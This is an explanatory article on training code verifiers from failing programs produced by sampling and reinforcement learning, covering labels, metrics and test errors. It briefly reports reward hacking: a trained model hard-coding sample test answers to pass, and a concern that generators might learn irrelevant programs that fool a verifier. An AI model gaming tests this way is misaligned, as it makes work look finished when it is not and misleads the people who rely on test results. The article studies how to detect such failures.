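# Training code verifiers on failing programs from sampling and reinforcement learning

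## Why failing programs are used to train verifiers

A code verifier is a machine-learning model that reads a programming problem and a proposed solution and estimates, without running the program, how likely it is to be correct. Researchers train verifiers mostly on the output of other models. A language model that writes code, called the generator, produces many wrong programs along with the right ones, and running them on a set of tests easily shows which ones pass. The failing programs serve as negative examples. Training adjusts the verifier's internal numbers slightly after each labelled program, so that it learns to score failing programs near 0 and passing programs near 1.

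A general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on labelled failures can miss nearly all of them. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked an open model, Qwen3-30B, to judge from records of coding agents' work whether each agent had finished its task. Coding agents are generators that edit files and run commands in a software project over many steps. The model flagged 51 of 14,704 failed runs. After training on runs that tests had marked as passed or failed, it flagged 9,426 of the 14,704, or 64%, and its accuracy over all runs rose from 57% to 78%.

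Other models err in the opposite direction. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve language models reviewed short hardware designs, and they rejected correct designs 325 times but missed bugs 59 times. An untrained reviewer may lean either way, and training on labelled examples of both correct and incorrect programs can fix the bias.

### One problem and three programs

*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with a small problem from APPS, a public collection of coding exercises. The problem is to write a function that returns the first perfect square greater than a given integer. In its four tests, an input of 6 should return 9, 36 should return 49, 0 should return 1, and −5 should return 0.

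A generator picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can give a different program each time. Suppose it produced these three.

```python
# Program A
def next_perfect_square(n):
    k = 0
    while k * k <= n:
        k = k + 1
    return k * k

# Program B
def next_perfect_square(n):
    k = 1
    while k * k <= n:
        k = k + 1
    return k * k

# Program C
def next_perfect_square(n):
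    return (math.floor(math.sqrt(n)) + 1) ** 2
```

Program A counts up from 0 until the square exceeds the input, and it is correct. Program B starts from 1, so it can never return 0. Program C uses a correct formula for inputs of zero or more, but it calls Python's maths library without importing it, so Python stops with an error every time.

| Program | Input 6 | Input 36 | Input 0 | Input −5 | Pass rate | Execution label |
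|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | pass |
| B | 9 | 49 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 3 of 4 | fail, wrong output |
| C | error | error | error | error | 0 of 4 | fail, crash |

The execution label is the result of running the program. It can be pass or fail, the kind of failure, or the pass rate, which is the share of tests the program passes. The generator's success rate is the share of its programs that pass every test, here one in three. B is a near-miss because it passes most tests and differs from A by one character. B and C are natural negatives, which are wrong programs that a generator wrote while trying to solve the problem.

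Without the −5 test, B would pass. This would be a false pass, which means that the tests accept a wrong program. A false fail means that the tests reject a correct program.

### Why not simply run the tests?

The tests above check a program in a fraction of a second, but someone had to write them. Developers who ask for a code suggestion rarely supply tests, and Inala and colleagues list further obstacles: software the project depends on may not be installed, the surrounding code may be unfinished and impossible to run, and a generated program might delete files. A verifier needs tests only while researchers build its training data, and afterwards it works from the text alone.

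Running code safely also requires infrastructure. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses about twenty lines to write the program and its tests to a temporary folder, run them with a three-second limit, and return 1 or 0. According to its opening comment, real use requires a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training agents that work on whole software projects.

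The remaining reason comes from reinforcement learning. A generator writes several programs for a problem, and each attempt is called a rollout. Each program is tested and receives a reward, normally 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The training procedure adjusts the generator to make programs like the rewarded ones more likely, then repeats the cycle over thousands of problems. It learns from differences in reward between attempts, so if all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, the procedure has no basis for favoring any of them. This is one reason *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building such training problems, keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of pass-or-fail feedback in *SWE-RM*. Programs B and C both receive 0, although B needs only one character changed. A verifier could distinguish them by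 scoring B 0.6 and C 0.05.

When tests are missing, an alternative to training a verifier is to generate more tests. *CodeMidas* does this and uses no learned verifier. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, doubt that this will always work, because automatically generated tests leave gaps in coverage and the right output is hard to specify for open-ended tasks. Where trustworthy tests exist and run quickly, they are still better than a learned verifier, since a verifier trained on their results only imitates them.

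### Best-of-N, AUC and calibration error

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Inala and colleagues report that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, solved 4% of APPS test problems with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 24% of the problems, so a perfect verifier would raise the solve rate from 4% to 24%.

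An imperfect one runs into a ceiling. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive it for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of samples that are correct and α the share of wrong samples that the verifier accepts, and suppose that it accepts every correct one. As N grows, the chance that the chosen program is correct approaches

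p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program but also accepts 10% of incorrect ones. Given 100 programs, 20 of them correct, it accepts the 20 correct programs and 8 incorrect ones, so a program picked at random from those accepted has a 71% chance of being correct. Drawing more samples does not improve this chance, because the numbers of correct and incorrect programs accepted grow in proportion. On a harder problem, where only 4 programs in 100 are correct, the chance falls to about 29%. Rejecting correct programs does less damage, because a verifier that accepts no incorrect programs only needs more samples to find a correct one.

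Best-of-N depends only on which program the verifier scores highest, while AUC measures how well it ranks correct programs above wrong ones across the whole list. AUC is the chance that a random correct program scores above a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose two correct programs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong program, so the AUC is 0.83. If the second correct program had scored 0.2, it would score higher in only one of its three pairs and the AUC would fall to 0.67, but best-of-5 would still pick the program that scored 0.9.

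Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a verifier's scores are from the fraction of programs that are actually correct. If ten programs score 0.9 and six are correct, the gap for that group is 0.3. If ten others score 0.2 and two are correct, their gap is zero, and the ECE is the average over all twenty programs, 0.15. Shum and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.481 for a verifier trained on 500 examples, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

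These measures can disagree. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-N selection by 4.7% and 4.5%. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Reinforcement learning improved steadily when the better-calibrated verifier supplied the reward, but became unstable and collapsed with the other. Two verifiers are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a verifier can do well at best-of-N selection and still fail as a reward.

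### Sampled failures and planted bugs

Wrong programs can also be made deliberately. Changing the "<=" in Program A to "<" makes it return 36 for the input 36. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 planted bugs of this sort, made by altering correct solutions to short Python exercises in one place: swapping an operator, shifting a constant by one, or dropping a condition. Planted bugs are easy to make, their location is known, and each comes with a correct version of the program.

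The argument for natural negatives is that a verifier will be used on programs containing a generator's own mistakes. One edit on that list, shifting a constant by one, would produce Program B by changing 0 to 1, but none would produce Program C's missing library. Planted bugs and generators' mistakes therefore overlap only in part, though a defender of planted bugs might hope that a wide enough range of edits would cover most of what generators get wrong.

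Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested that hope outside code. They inserted errors into worked solutions for four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, and trained small language models to announce and correct them. In multiplication, at least 95% of a model's natural errors exactly matched an inserted error. Yet one model that recognised 83% of inserted errors recognised only 20% of natural ones. In the best case, the recognition rate fell from 100% to 78%, and in the worst, in Sudoku, from 94% to 8%. Training on the same errors was evidently not enough when they appeared in different places from the natural ones.

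Natural bugs in code also seem harder to spot than planted ones. On 42 hardware designds for which Mahmud had both a real bug from a language model and a planted one, the twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a generator's bug sits inside code that was produced to look right. These results measure how hard the bugs are to detect, so they don't show which kind makes better training data.

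The cleanest comparison of training on real and planted bugs predates today's code generators. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained small models to flag wrong variables and wrong operators in Python projects. All the models in the comparison first trained on about 150,000 planted bugs. They then trained on realistic data, where bugs are rare. One version of this data contained several hundred real bugs from project histories, and the other had planted bugs in their place. For wrong operators, real bugs raised precision (the share of flagged functions that really were buggy) from 27% to 52%, and recall (the share of bugs flagged) from 6% to 44%. For wrong variables, precision rose from 36% to 65% and recall from 6% to 14%. The first round of planted bugs also helped, since a model that skipped it flagged no wrong variables.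 Richter and Wehrheim (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector*, used 33,000 real bug fixes and improved existing detectors by up to 170% on simple Python bugs.

Those were human mistakes, and scarce ones. Sampled failures are plentiful, which removes the main reason for falling back on planted bugs.

One result seems to count against training on natural failures. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes comments on faulty code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then ranked competing critiques of them. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to check against. If so, the problem was the labels, and a failed test would have shown the raters that an answer was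 wrong. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which studies a critic for agents that operate graphical interfaces, is consistent with this explanation. Training on natural mistakes labelled by a GPT model left that critic worse than the baseline, apparently because so many labels were wrong.

The evidence that sampled failures are better than planted bugs for training code verifiers comes from related tasks. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train one copy of a model on sampled failures labelled by tests and another on planted bugs, then compare how well they judge new programs from a generator.

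The contrast is also less sharp than the two names suggest. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked agents to add a feature to a project and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Agents trained to repair code on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than agents trained on 3,000 bugs from other sets. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven programmers who tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model may do better. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect tampering, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steadily with size.

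Sampled failures also aren't representative of wrong code in general. They come from problems that have tests, often from programming contests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew theirs from 4,903 contest problems, each with at least five tests and a time limit of three seconds or less. Hu and Chong used real software projects but dropped the 16% of runs that were very long or had no submitted change, so their verifier never received the most tangled failures.

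The label "fail" covers only errors that tests catch. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open files only inside one directory. It checks this by comparing the start of the path, so it also accepts files in another directory whose name begins the same way. The function would pass tests that use ordinary paths, and a verifier trained on those results would learn to approve it.

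### From maths problems to code

The method comes from work on school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 word problems and trained a generator on the training portion. They stopped after two passes because longer training made its solutions too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier on them to predict, after every word or word fragment, whether the solution would turn out correct. On new problems, the verifier picked the solution it scored highest out of 100. This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times larger would have, but the verifier gave no benefit when there were few training problems.

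Two observations by Cobbe and colleagues carry over to code. First, selection improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse. This is a more severe limit than the ceiling described above, and it arises because a verifier with graded scores selects the highest-scoring solution, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. Second, a large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

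In 2022, CodeRL and CodeRanker (Inala and colleagues) applied learned critics and rankers to programs, using test results instead of final answers. Progress then slowed. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that most code verifiers remained small models that output only a score, while verifiers for maths and science learned to reason before answering. They attribute this to the cost of the full training procedure.

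Interest returned in 2025 as coding agents spread. Shum and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SWE-RM, a verifier that chooses among a model's attempts. It raised one Qwen model's score from 67.0% to 74.6% on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Hu and Chong list more than a dozen trained verifiers for coding agents, including SWE-RM, most of them from 2025 and 2026. These verifiers take as input the record of an agent's work, sometimes hundreds of steps long, instead of a five-line function. The supply of failures has grown too. The public collection used for *SWE-Critix* holds 258,000 such records, 103,000 of them failures.

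## Collecting failures from sampling and from reinforcement learning

Researchers collect failing programs in two ways. They can sample many solutions to each problem from a generator that has finished training and run the tests, or they can save the rollouts from a reinforcement learning run, which already runs the tests to compute the reward. Sampling takes extra computing time but lets researchers choose how many programs to generate for each problem. Saving rollouts takes almost no extra computing time, but the generator changes during the run, so early failures differ from later ones.

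### Sampling from a fixed generator

For CodeRanker, Inala and colleagues sampled 100 programs per APPS training problem from each of four generators, ran every program on the problem's tests and stored the result. They first fine-tuned three of the generators, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo, on APPS. Like Cobbe and colleagues, they made only two passes over the data to keep the programs varied. Instead of fine-tuning Codex, the fourth generator, they put a worked example in its prompt. Codex alone produced about 70,000 correct programs and 320,000 wrong ones.

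Later studies follow the same steps but sample different numbers of programs. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2026), Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues drew 128 programs per problem from a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. They took problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of school arithmetic problems, which the model answered with short programs. For *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew 50 programs per problem, in Python, C++ and Java, from several model families. In *ACECODER* (2025), Zeng, Jiang and colleagues drew only 16 per question, but they had 87,149 questions. They sampled from the Qwen model that they then trained as the verifier, so that it would learn from its own mistakes.

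Temperature is the setting that matters most here. It controls how often the generator picks something other than its most likely next token (a word or word fragment). Orlanski and colleagues counted how many of 128 programs were distinct at different temperatures, using their evaluation problems:

| Temperature | Contest problems | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 123 | 53 |
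| 1.0 | 127 | 87 |

At a temperature of 0.2, sampling 128 arithmetic programs yields only 11 distinct ones. Raising the temperature reduces duplication but makes each program more likely to be wrong. When Inala and colleagues raised Codex's temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, its success rate fell from 35% to 26%, but the share of exercises with at least one correct program among 100 rose from 70% to 88%. A low temperature is therefore better for getting a single answer. Training data should include right and wrong programs for as many problems as possible, and a high temperature yields both for more problems. Inala and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.9 for this reason, and Orlanski's and Venkatkrishna's teams used 1.0.

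### Which samples to keep

Even at a temperature of 1.0, about a third of the arithmetic programs were repeats, which would count several times in training if left in. Orlanski and colleagues formatted every program with Black, a tool that rewrites Python code in one standard layout, and then removed exact matches. This test is crude because it keeps both programs when they differ only in a variable name. They also took at most six pairs of one correct and one incorrect program from each problem, which stops problems with dozens of passing programs from dominating the data.

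Orlanski and colleagues also used Black to reformat both the training and evaluation programs, because the tool that extracted programs for two of the evaluation sets left unnatural spacing in them. Otherwise, the verifier would have been evaluated on a layout that was absent from its training data.

Truncated programs have misleading labels. A generator with a limit of 1,024 tokens may stop in the middle of a line, and Python then reports a syntax error in a program that might have turned out correct. Orlanski and colleagues dropped every program with a syntax error to be safe. On contest problems, these programs were indeed longer, averaging about 1,220 tokens compared with about 900 for all programs. Inala and colleagues instead kept syntax errors as one of the kinds of failure that CodeRanker learns to predict.

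Dropping programs with syntax errors from the training data seems to have done little harm. The verifiers that Orlanski and colleagues trained without these programs still ranked them near the bottom, at an average of 97 out of 128.

Zeng and colleagues went further and left out every program that failed all its tests, because a small syntax error or a missing package often causes a score of zero. In the perfect-square example, this would remove Program C, with its missing import, and keep Program B. It would also remove programs that run but solve the wrong problem, which a verifier should be trained on. For coding agents, the equivalent step is to remove broken runs. Shum and colleagues excluded runs that were incomplete or contained malformed tool calls, leaving about 100,000 runs.

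### How many problems are usable

Most training methods for verifiers work best with a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem, and some require both. Suppose the generator's success rate on a problem is p and it writes n programs independently. All of them pass with probability pⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

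1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the generator solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 16 samples give a usable mix of correct and failing programs about 15% of the time, and 100 samples do so about 63% of the time.

| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 39% | 63% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
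| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the generator fails only once in 100 attempts is as hard to use as one that it solves only once in 100.

An average success rate is a poor guide to how many problems will be usable. Orlanski and colleagues found an average of 14 passing programs among about 125 distinct ones for each contest problem, a success rate of roughly 11%. Only 36% of the contest problems had any passing programs, compared with 99% of the arithmetic problems. If every contest problem had the 11% success rate, 128 samples would almost always include a pass. Instead, the passes were concentrated in the problems that had any, at about 39 per problem.

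The other datasets shrank too. Zeng and colleagues formed pairs from 46,618 of their 87,149 questions, under a rule that also required a clear gap in pass rate. Venkatkrishna and colleagues started with 4,903 problems and kept 1,247 for training. Their evaluation sets use at most another 744, so around 2,900 problems were dropped, some by random subsampling.

Filtering out the hardest problems removes many failures on the problems where a user would most like help choosing a program. A verifier that scores one program at a time can still train on these failures. But if a problem has only failing programs, the verifier can learn to give a low score to any program for that problem, regardless of the code. Faulty tests can also make a problem look too hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning on real software tasks, every attempt failed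 in 20.7% of the groups of rollouts. Of those groups, 68.8% belonged to tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions.

On the easiest problems, fewer failures are lost, and the loss is less obvious. When a generator nearly always solves a problem, its rare failures are slips rather than signs of missing knowledge, and these are the failures that remain once a generator becomes good. Collecting them takes many samples, because at a success rate of 99%, 100 programs contain one failure on average.

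None of the sampling studies above adjusts n to the problem, which looks wasteful. At a success rate of 0.5, eight programs nearly always include both a pass and a failure, so the other 92 of a hundred would be better used on a problem with a rate of 0.01. Sampling each problem until both results appear, up to some maximum, would adjust n automatically.

Another remedy for hard problems is to add each problem's reference solution as a positive example. In the contest data of Orlanski and colleagues, this could rescue up to 64% of the problems. But people and language models write differently, so if every correct program for the hard problems came from a person and every wrong one from a generator, a verifier could do well in training by recognising the author. Formatting the programs with Black would remove differences in layout but not in names, comments or structure. Adding passing programs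 from a different generator would carry a milder form of the same risk.

### Reusing rollouts from reinforcement learning

In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took their training data from a reinforcement learning run instead of sampling programs separately. The run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem. Their procedure had six steps.

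1. They trained the generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with at least five tests each.
2. For each problem the generator wrote eight programs at a temperature of 0.6, and the tests gave each one a verdict.
3. They threw away all rollouts from the first 100 steps.
4. From the rest they paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one. This gave 52,574 pairs.
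5. They added programs written for other problems as extra negatives, in about 30% of the data.
6. They trained the verifier, CodeScaler, on the result for three passes, starting from an existing general-purpose reward model.

The argument for using reinforcement learning rollouts is that a generator passes through many levels of skill during training, so its programs vary in quality without prompting several different models. Training also produces many programs. Zhu and colleagues report batches of 128 for their reinforcement learning. If that means 128 problems per step in this run too, the 150 steps they kept contain about 154,000 programs with test results.

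Each visit to a problem yields only eight programs, however, so a problem with a success rate of 0.01 gives a usable group only 8% of the time (first column of the table). DeepCoder includes a problem only if an official solution passes all its tests, so Zhu and colleagues could have used these solutions as positives when a group had no correct program, but they took positives only from the rollouts.

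*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports a better yield from its software-task runs than the formula might suggest. Of 3,840 groups, 62% contained both successes and failures and 21% contained only failures. In the remaining groups, about 18%, every attempt presumably succeeded. A run will waste fewer groups if its tasks suit the generator.

The choice of problems also affects the verifier. Zhu and colleagues trained a second verifier on rollouts from KodCode, a collection in which a language model wrote the tests. When they used it as the reward for training another generator, it did worse than the first on all three benchmarks they compared.

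Many of the programs taken from other problems are correct solutions to their original problem. Zhu and colleagues paired them with a different problem and used them as negatives because they worried that a generator rewarded by a verifier might learn to produce a polished but irrelevant program that scores well on every problem. Training on these mismatched pairs teaches the verifier to check that the code addresses the problem. The pairs can be labeled without running the programs, since a program that sorts a list, for example, will fail a problem about perfect squares.

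To see how much augmentation was needed, they trained versions with 0%, 30% and 50% of the data augmented this way. On a held-out set that included mismatched programs, the AUCs were 0.911, 0.990 and 0.990. So 30% was enough, and even the version with none had mostly learned to reject mismatched programs from ordinary failures. The test set contained the same kind of negative as the extra data, so the gain does not show that the verifier got better at spotting bugs in relevant programs.

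### How the failures change during a run

In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of how failures change. They trained two models with GRPO to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and sorted 258,560 rollouts by the stage at which they failed. A design could fail to compile, or compile but behave wrongly in simulation.

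In the first model's run, about 60% of the earliest rollouts failed to compile and 17% behaved wrongly. Liu and colleagues report cumulative percentages from the start of training, which understate the change. The cumulative share that failed to compile fell to 46% by step 100 and 28% by the end of the run, near step 500, so the rate after step 100 must have averaged about 23%. The cumulative share that behaved wrongly rose slowly to 21%. These figures are approximate because they sorted the training rollouts using rules of thumb based on the reward and the text.

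Their test on 156 separate problems shows the same shift. Before training, 37% of the first model's failures were designs that compiled but behaved wrongly. After training, the share was 59%, although the model failed less often overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that the share rose because designs that would once have failed to compile now reached the simulator, where many of them failed, and not because the model had become worse at logic.

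Two studies of ordinary software suggest the same thing, though they compare only the model before and after training. In *RLPF* (2026), which rewards a generator for fast code, compilation failures on the test set fell from 266 to 131 while correct programs rose from 34 to 167. Crashes rose from 6 to 8 because more programs compiled and ran. In *DHRCL* (2026), averaged over six benchmarks, syntax errors fell from 8.0% to 4.8% of programs, crashes from 9.7% to 5.9% and timeouts from 4.8% to 2.9%. The trained model solved 50.3%, which leaves about 36% that ran but gave a wrong answer, nearly three quarters of its failures.

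The trend does not always hold. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains vision-and-language models to act as embodied agents. Runtime errors affected fewer than 5% of test episodes up to round 20, but 63% to 69% between rounds 24 and 32. They fell to 14% by round 64, after changes that included cutting off loops of repeated errors. The problem was easy to miss at first because the success rate was still rising. Anyone saving rollouts should therefore record the step and the kind of failure with each one, since a batch from the middle of a run like this would consist mostly of one mistake.

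Rollouts also become more alike. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the generator's choices are, generally fell during training on code. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains models to write programs with machine-checked proofs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on one code-writing task, and the average response shrank from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300. Late rollouts therefore probably contain more near-repeats, so removing duplicates matters more for them than for early ones.

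Early rollouts mostly supply crude failures, such as code that doesn't compile or an answer split into fragments. When Zhu and colleagues later trained generators with CodeScaler as the reward, the share of responses without valid code first rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250 it had fallen to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and fragmented answers had almost vanished by step 150. This fits their decision to discard the first 100 steps, although their experiments don't include a verifier trained on the whole run. Compilers already catch most of these failures, so a verifier gains little from training on thousands of them.

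Late rollouts supply programs that run but give wrong answers, which are harder to judge by eye and closer to what a trained generator will produce in use. The problems that yield both passing and failing programs also change during training. The chance that eight rollouts contain both a pass and a fail rises from 8% to 57% when a generator's success rate on a hard problem goes from 0.01 to 0.1, and falls from 57% to 8% when its success rate on an easy problem goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Rollouts on easy problems are therefore best collected early and those on hard problems late, which is a reason to keep some from every stage.

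In one of Liu and colleagues' two runs, the trained model failed all ten attempts at each of 13 problems that it had usually solved before training. Only early rollouts would contain passing designs for those problems, which is another reason to collect rollouts from early in training.

Mixing programs from different stages of training can mislead a verifier, because later programs pass more often. If programs also get shorter during training, the verifier could learn that short programs tend to be correct only because most short programs came from later stages. Pairing programs from the same group of rollouts avoids this, since the same version of the generator wrote both.

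## Labelling programs by running tests, and how the labels go wrong

Running a program on its tests shows whether it passes and can also show how it fails. If the program crashes, Python reports the type of error and the line where it stopped. If it finishes, researchers can compare its output with the expected output. They choose how much of this information to keep in the label, but every kind of label depends on the tests being correct.

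### Kinds of execution label

Zhu and colleagues point out that programming contests use both pass-or-fail labels and pass rates. Some accept only a program that passes every test, while others give points for each test passed. Pass-or-fail labels take less compute to collect because testing can stop early. Orlanski and colleagues stopped testing each contest program at its first error, which is enough to label it as failing but leaves its pass rate unknown.

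A pass rate also depends on which tests someone happened to write. Program B, which counts up from 1 and can never return 0, passes three of the four perfect-square tests. If three of the four inputs had been negative, it would have passed only one.

Inala and colleagues kept the most detail in their labels for CodeRanker. They split failures into execution errors, where the program crashes or runs out of time, and wrong outputs, which they call intent errors. The ten classes of execution error are an undefined name, an unsuitable value, an unsuitable type, a list index out of range, a missing dictionary key, an attempt to read more input than there is, a timeout, a syntax error, a missing function, and everything else. The nine classes of wrong output are no output, an empty list, the wrong type, a list of the wrong length, a whole number off by at most 10, a whole number off by more than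 10, a text whose length is off by at most 3, a text whose length is off by more than 3, and everything else. The label can also include the line number of an execution error, or −1 if there was none.

The three perfect-square programs get these labels:

| Label | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Pass rate | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Three-way | correct | wrong output | execution error |
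| Class of wrong output | none | whole number off by at most 10 | none |
| Class of execution error | none | none | undefined name |
| Line of execution error | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The detailed labels describe symptoms rather than causes. Python stops at line 2 of Program C because `math` is undefined, but the fix is to import `math` above the function.

Program C's label also depends on the test harness, the software that runs programs and compares their outputs. Some harnesses import common libraries before running a program. With such a harness, Program C would pass three tests and crash only on −5, because Python's `math.sqrt` doesn't accept negative numbers. Its pass rate would rise from 0 to 75%, and its error class would change to "unsuitable value".

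Execution errors made up 44% of the wrong programs that Inala and colleagues collected from Codex for training, and 59% of those from the smallest GPT-Neo, a weaker generator. A stronger generator therefore supplies relatively fewer examples of the ten crash classes. Whether such fine-grained labels improve a verifier depends on the training objective, which the next section covers.

### How wrong programs pass

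Many false passes come from having too few tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, so a program that mishandles empty lists will pass if none of those tests includes an empty list.

Contest problems usually have more tests, but datasets often lack the original ones. Codeforces, a large contest site, shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the CodeContests collection, describes making new tests by altering existing inputs, then dropping problems whose tests were still too weak. Together, these steps cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%. The second step applied only to the validation and test problems, so the training problems, which researchers use to build verifiers, may have weaker tests. A high average number of tests doesn't guarantee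 that each problem is well tested either, because some problems have far fewer tests and some tests check nearly the same case.

A program can also pass by storing the answers. The line `return {6: 9, 36: 49, 0: 1, -5: 0}[n]` passes all four perfect-square tests and crashes on every other input. A generator is likely to write this only if the tests appear in its prompt, such as in the problem statement's examples. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, trained a model called X-Coder on synthetic contest problems and inspected 700 of its programs. Of these, 56 hard-coded the sample answers and four gave a constant or similarly empty guess. The hidden tests failed 59 of these 60 programs. Keeping most of the tests out of the prompt therefore removes most of this problem.

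### How correct programs fail

Many problems have several right answers, and a test that compares the output with one stored answer rejects all the others. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ordering tasks so that each one comes after those it depends on, which can usually be done in many ways. The remedy is a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is a valid answer to the given input.

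Even the perfect-square problem could cause a false fail. Given −5, the reference solution in APPS returns `False` instead of `0`. Python treats the two as equal, so the solution passes, but a harness that compared printed text would reject it.

The test input can also break the problem's rules. In the ordering example, two tasks might each have to come before the other, so no valid order exists. A correct program may then crash or print something meaningless. Wang and colleagues wrote validators, programs that check inputs against the rules, and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests were valid. Professional problem setters make this mistake too. One problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect test.

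Other false fails come from the test setup. A correct program may exceed the time limit because the computer is busy or because the limit was set for a faster language. It may also need a library that the test environment lacks. These failures look the same in the data as those caused by a slow algorithm or a forgotten import.

Synthetic problems add another source of error because they have no official solution to supply the expected outputs. Wu and colleagues had several models solve each problem, ran the solutions on each input, and took the most common output as correct. Suppose five of eight models start counting from 1 in the perfect-square problem. The expected output for −5 is then 1, so the correct Program A fails and the wrong Program B passes.

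Wu and colleagues measured how often voting goes wrong on 500 contest problems with known answers, using 20 tests per problem. When one model wrote eight solutions per problem, 5.27% of the voted outputs were wrong. If these errors were independent, only about 34% of the 20-test suites would be free of them, and a correct program would fail at least one test on the other 66% of problems. In practice, errors cluster in particular problems. Wu and colleagues also checked 150 of their synthetic problems by hand and found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of them. In 94% of those, the expected output was empty. They added a filter to remove such cases.

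This kind of error distorts a pass rate less than it distorts a pass-or-fail label. If one of 20 tests has the wrong expected output, a correct program's pass rate drops to 95%, but its pass-or-fail label changes from pass to fail.

### What small error rates do to each class

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs and 5% are correct. All the correct programs pass the tests, but so do 2% of the wrong ones. Of the 69 programs that pass, 19 are wrong, or about 28%. The 931 programs that fail are all wrong. Even if 15% of the correct programs also failed, they would add only about eight programs to the failing class, less than 1% of its total.

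With a strong generator, the problem reverses, and many of the programs that fail the tests can be correct. Suppose that 95% of 1,000 generated programs are correct, and that the tests catch every wrong program but also reject 2% of the correct ones. The failing class then contains 50 wrong programs and 19 correct ones, so 28% of it is mislabelled. If the tests reject 15% of correct programs, this rises to 74%.

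In general, let p be the share of programs that are correct, a the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and b the share of correct programs that they reject. The share of the passing class that is wrong is

(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − b)],

and the share of the failing class that is correct is

pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The same calculation applies to a single problem, where p may be very different from the average. A pass label is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and a fail label is more likely to be wrong on an easy one. This matters especially for the natural negatives, because a good generator's rare mistakes on easy problems are mixed with correct programs that the tests reject.

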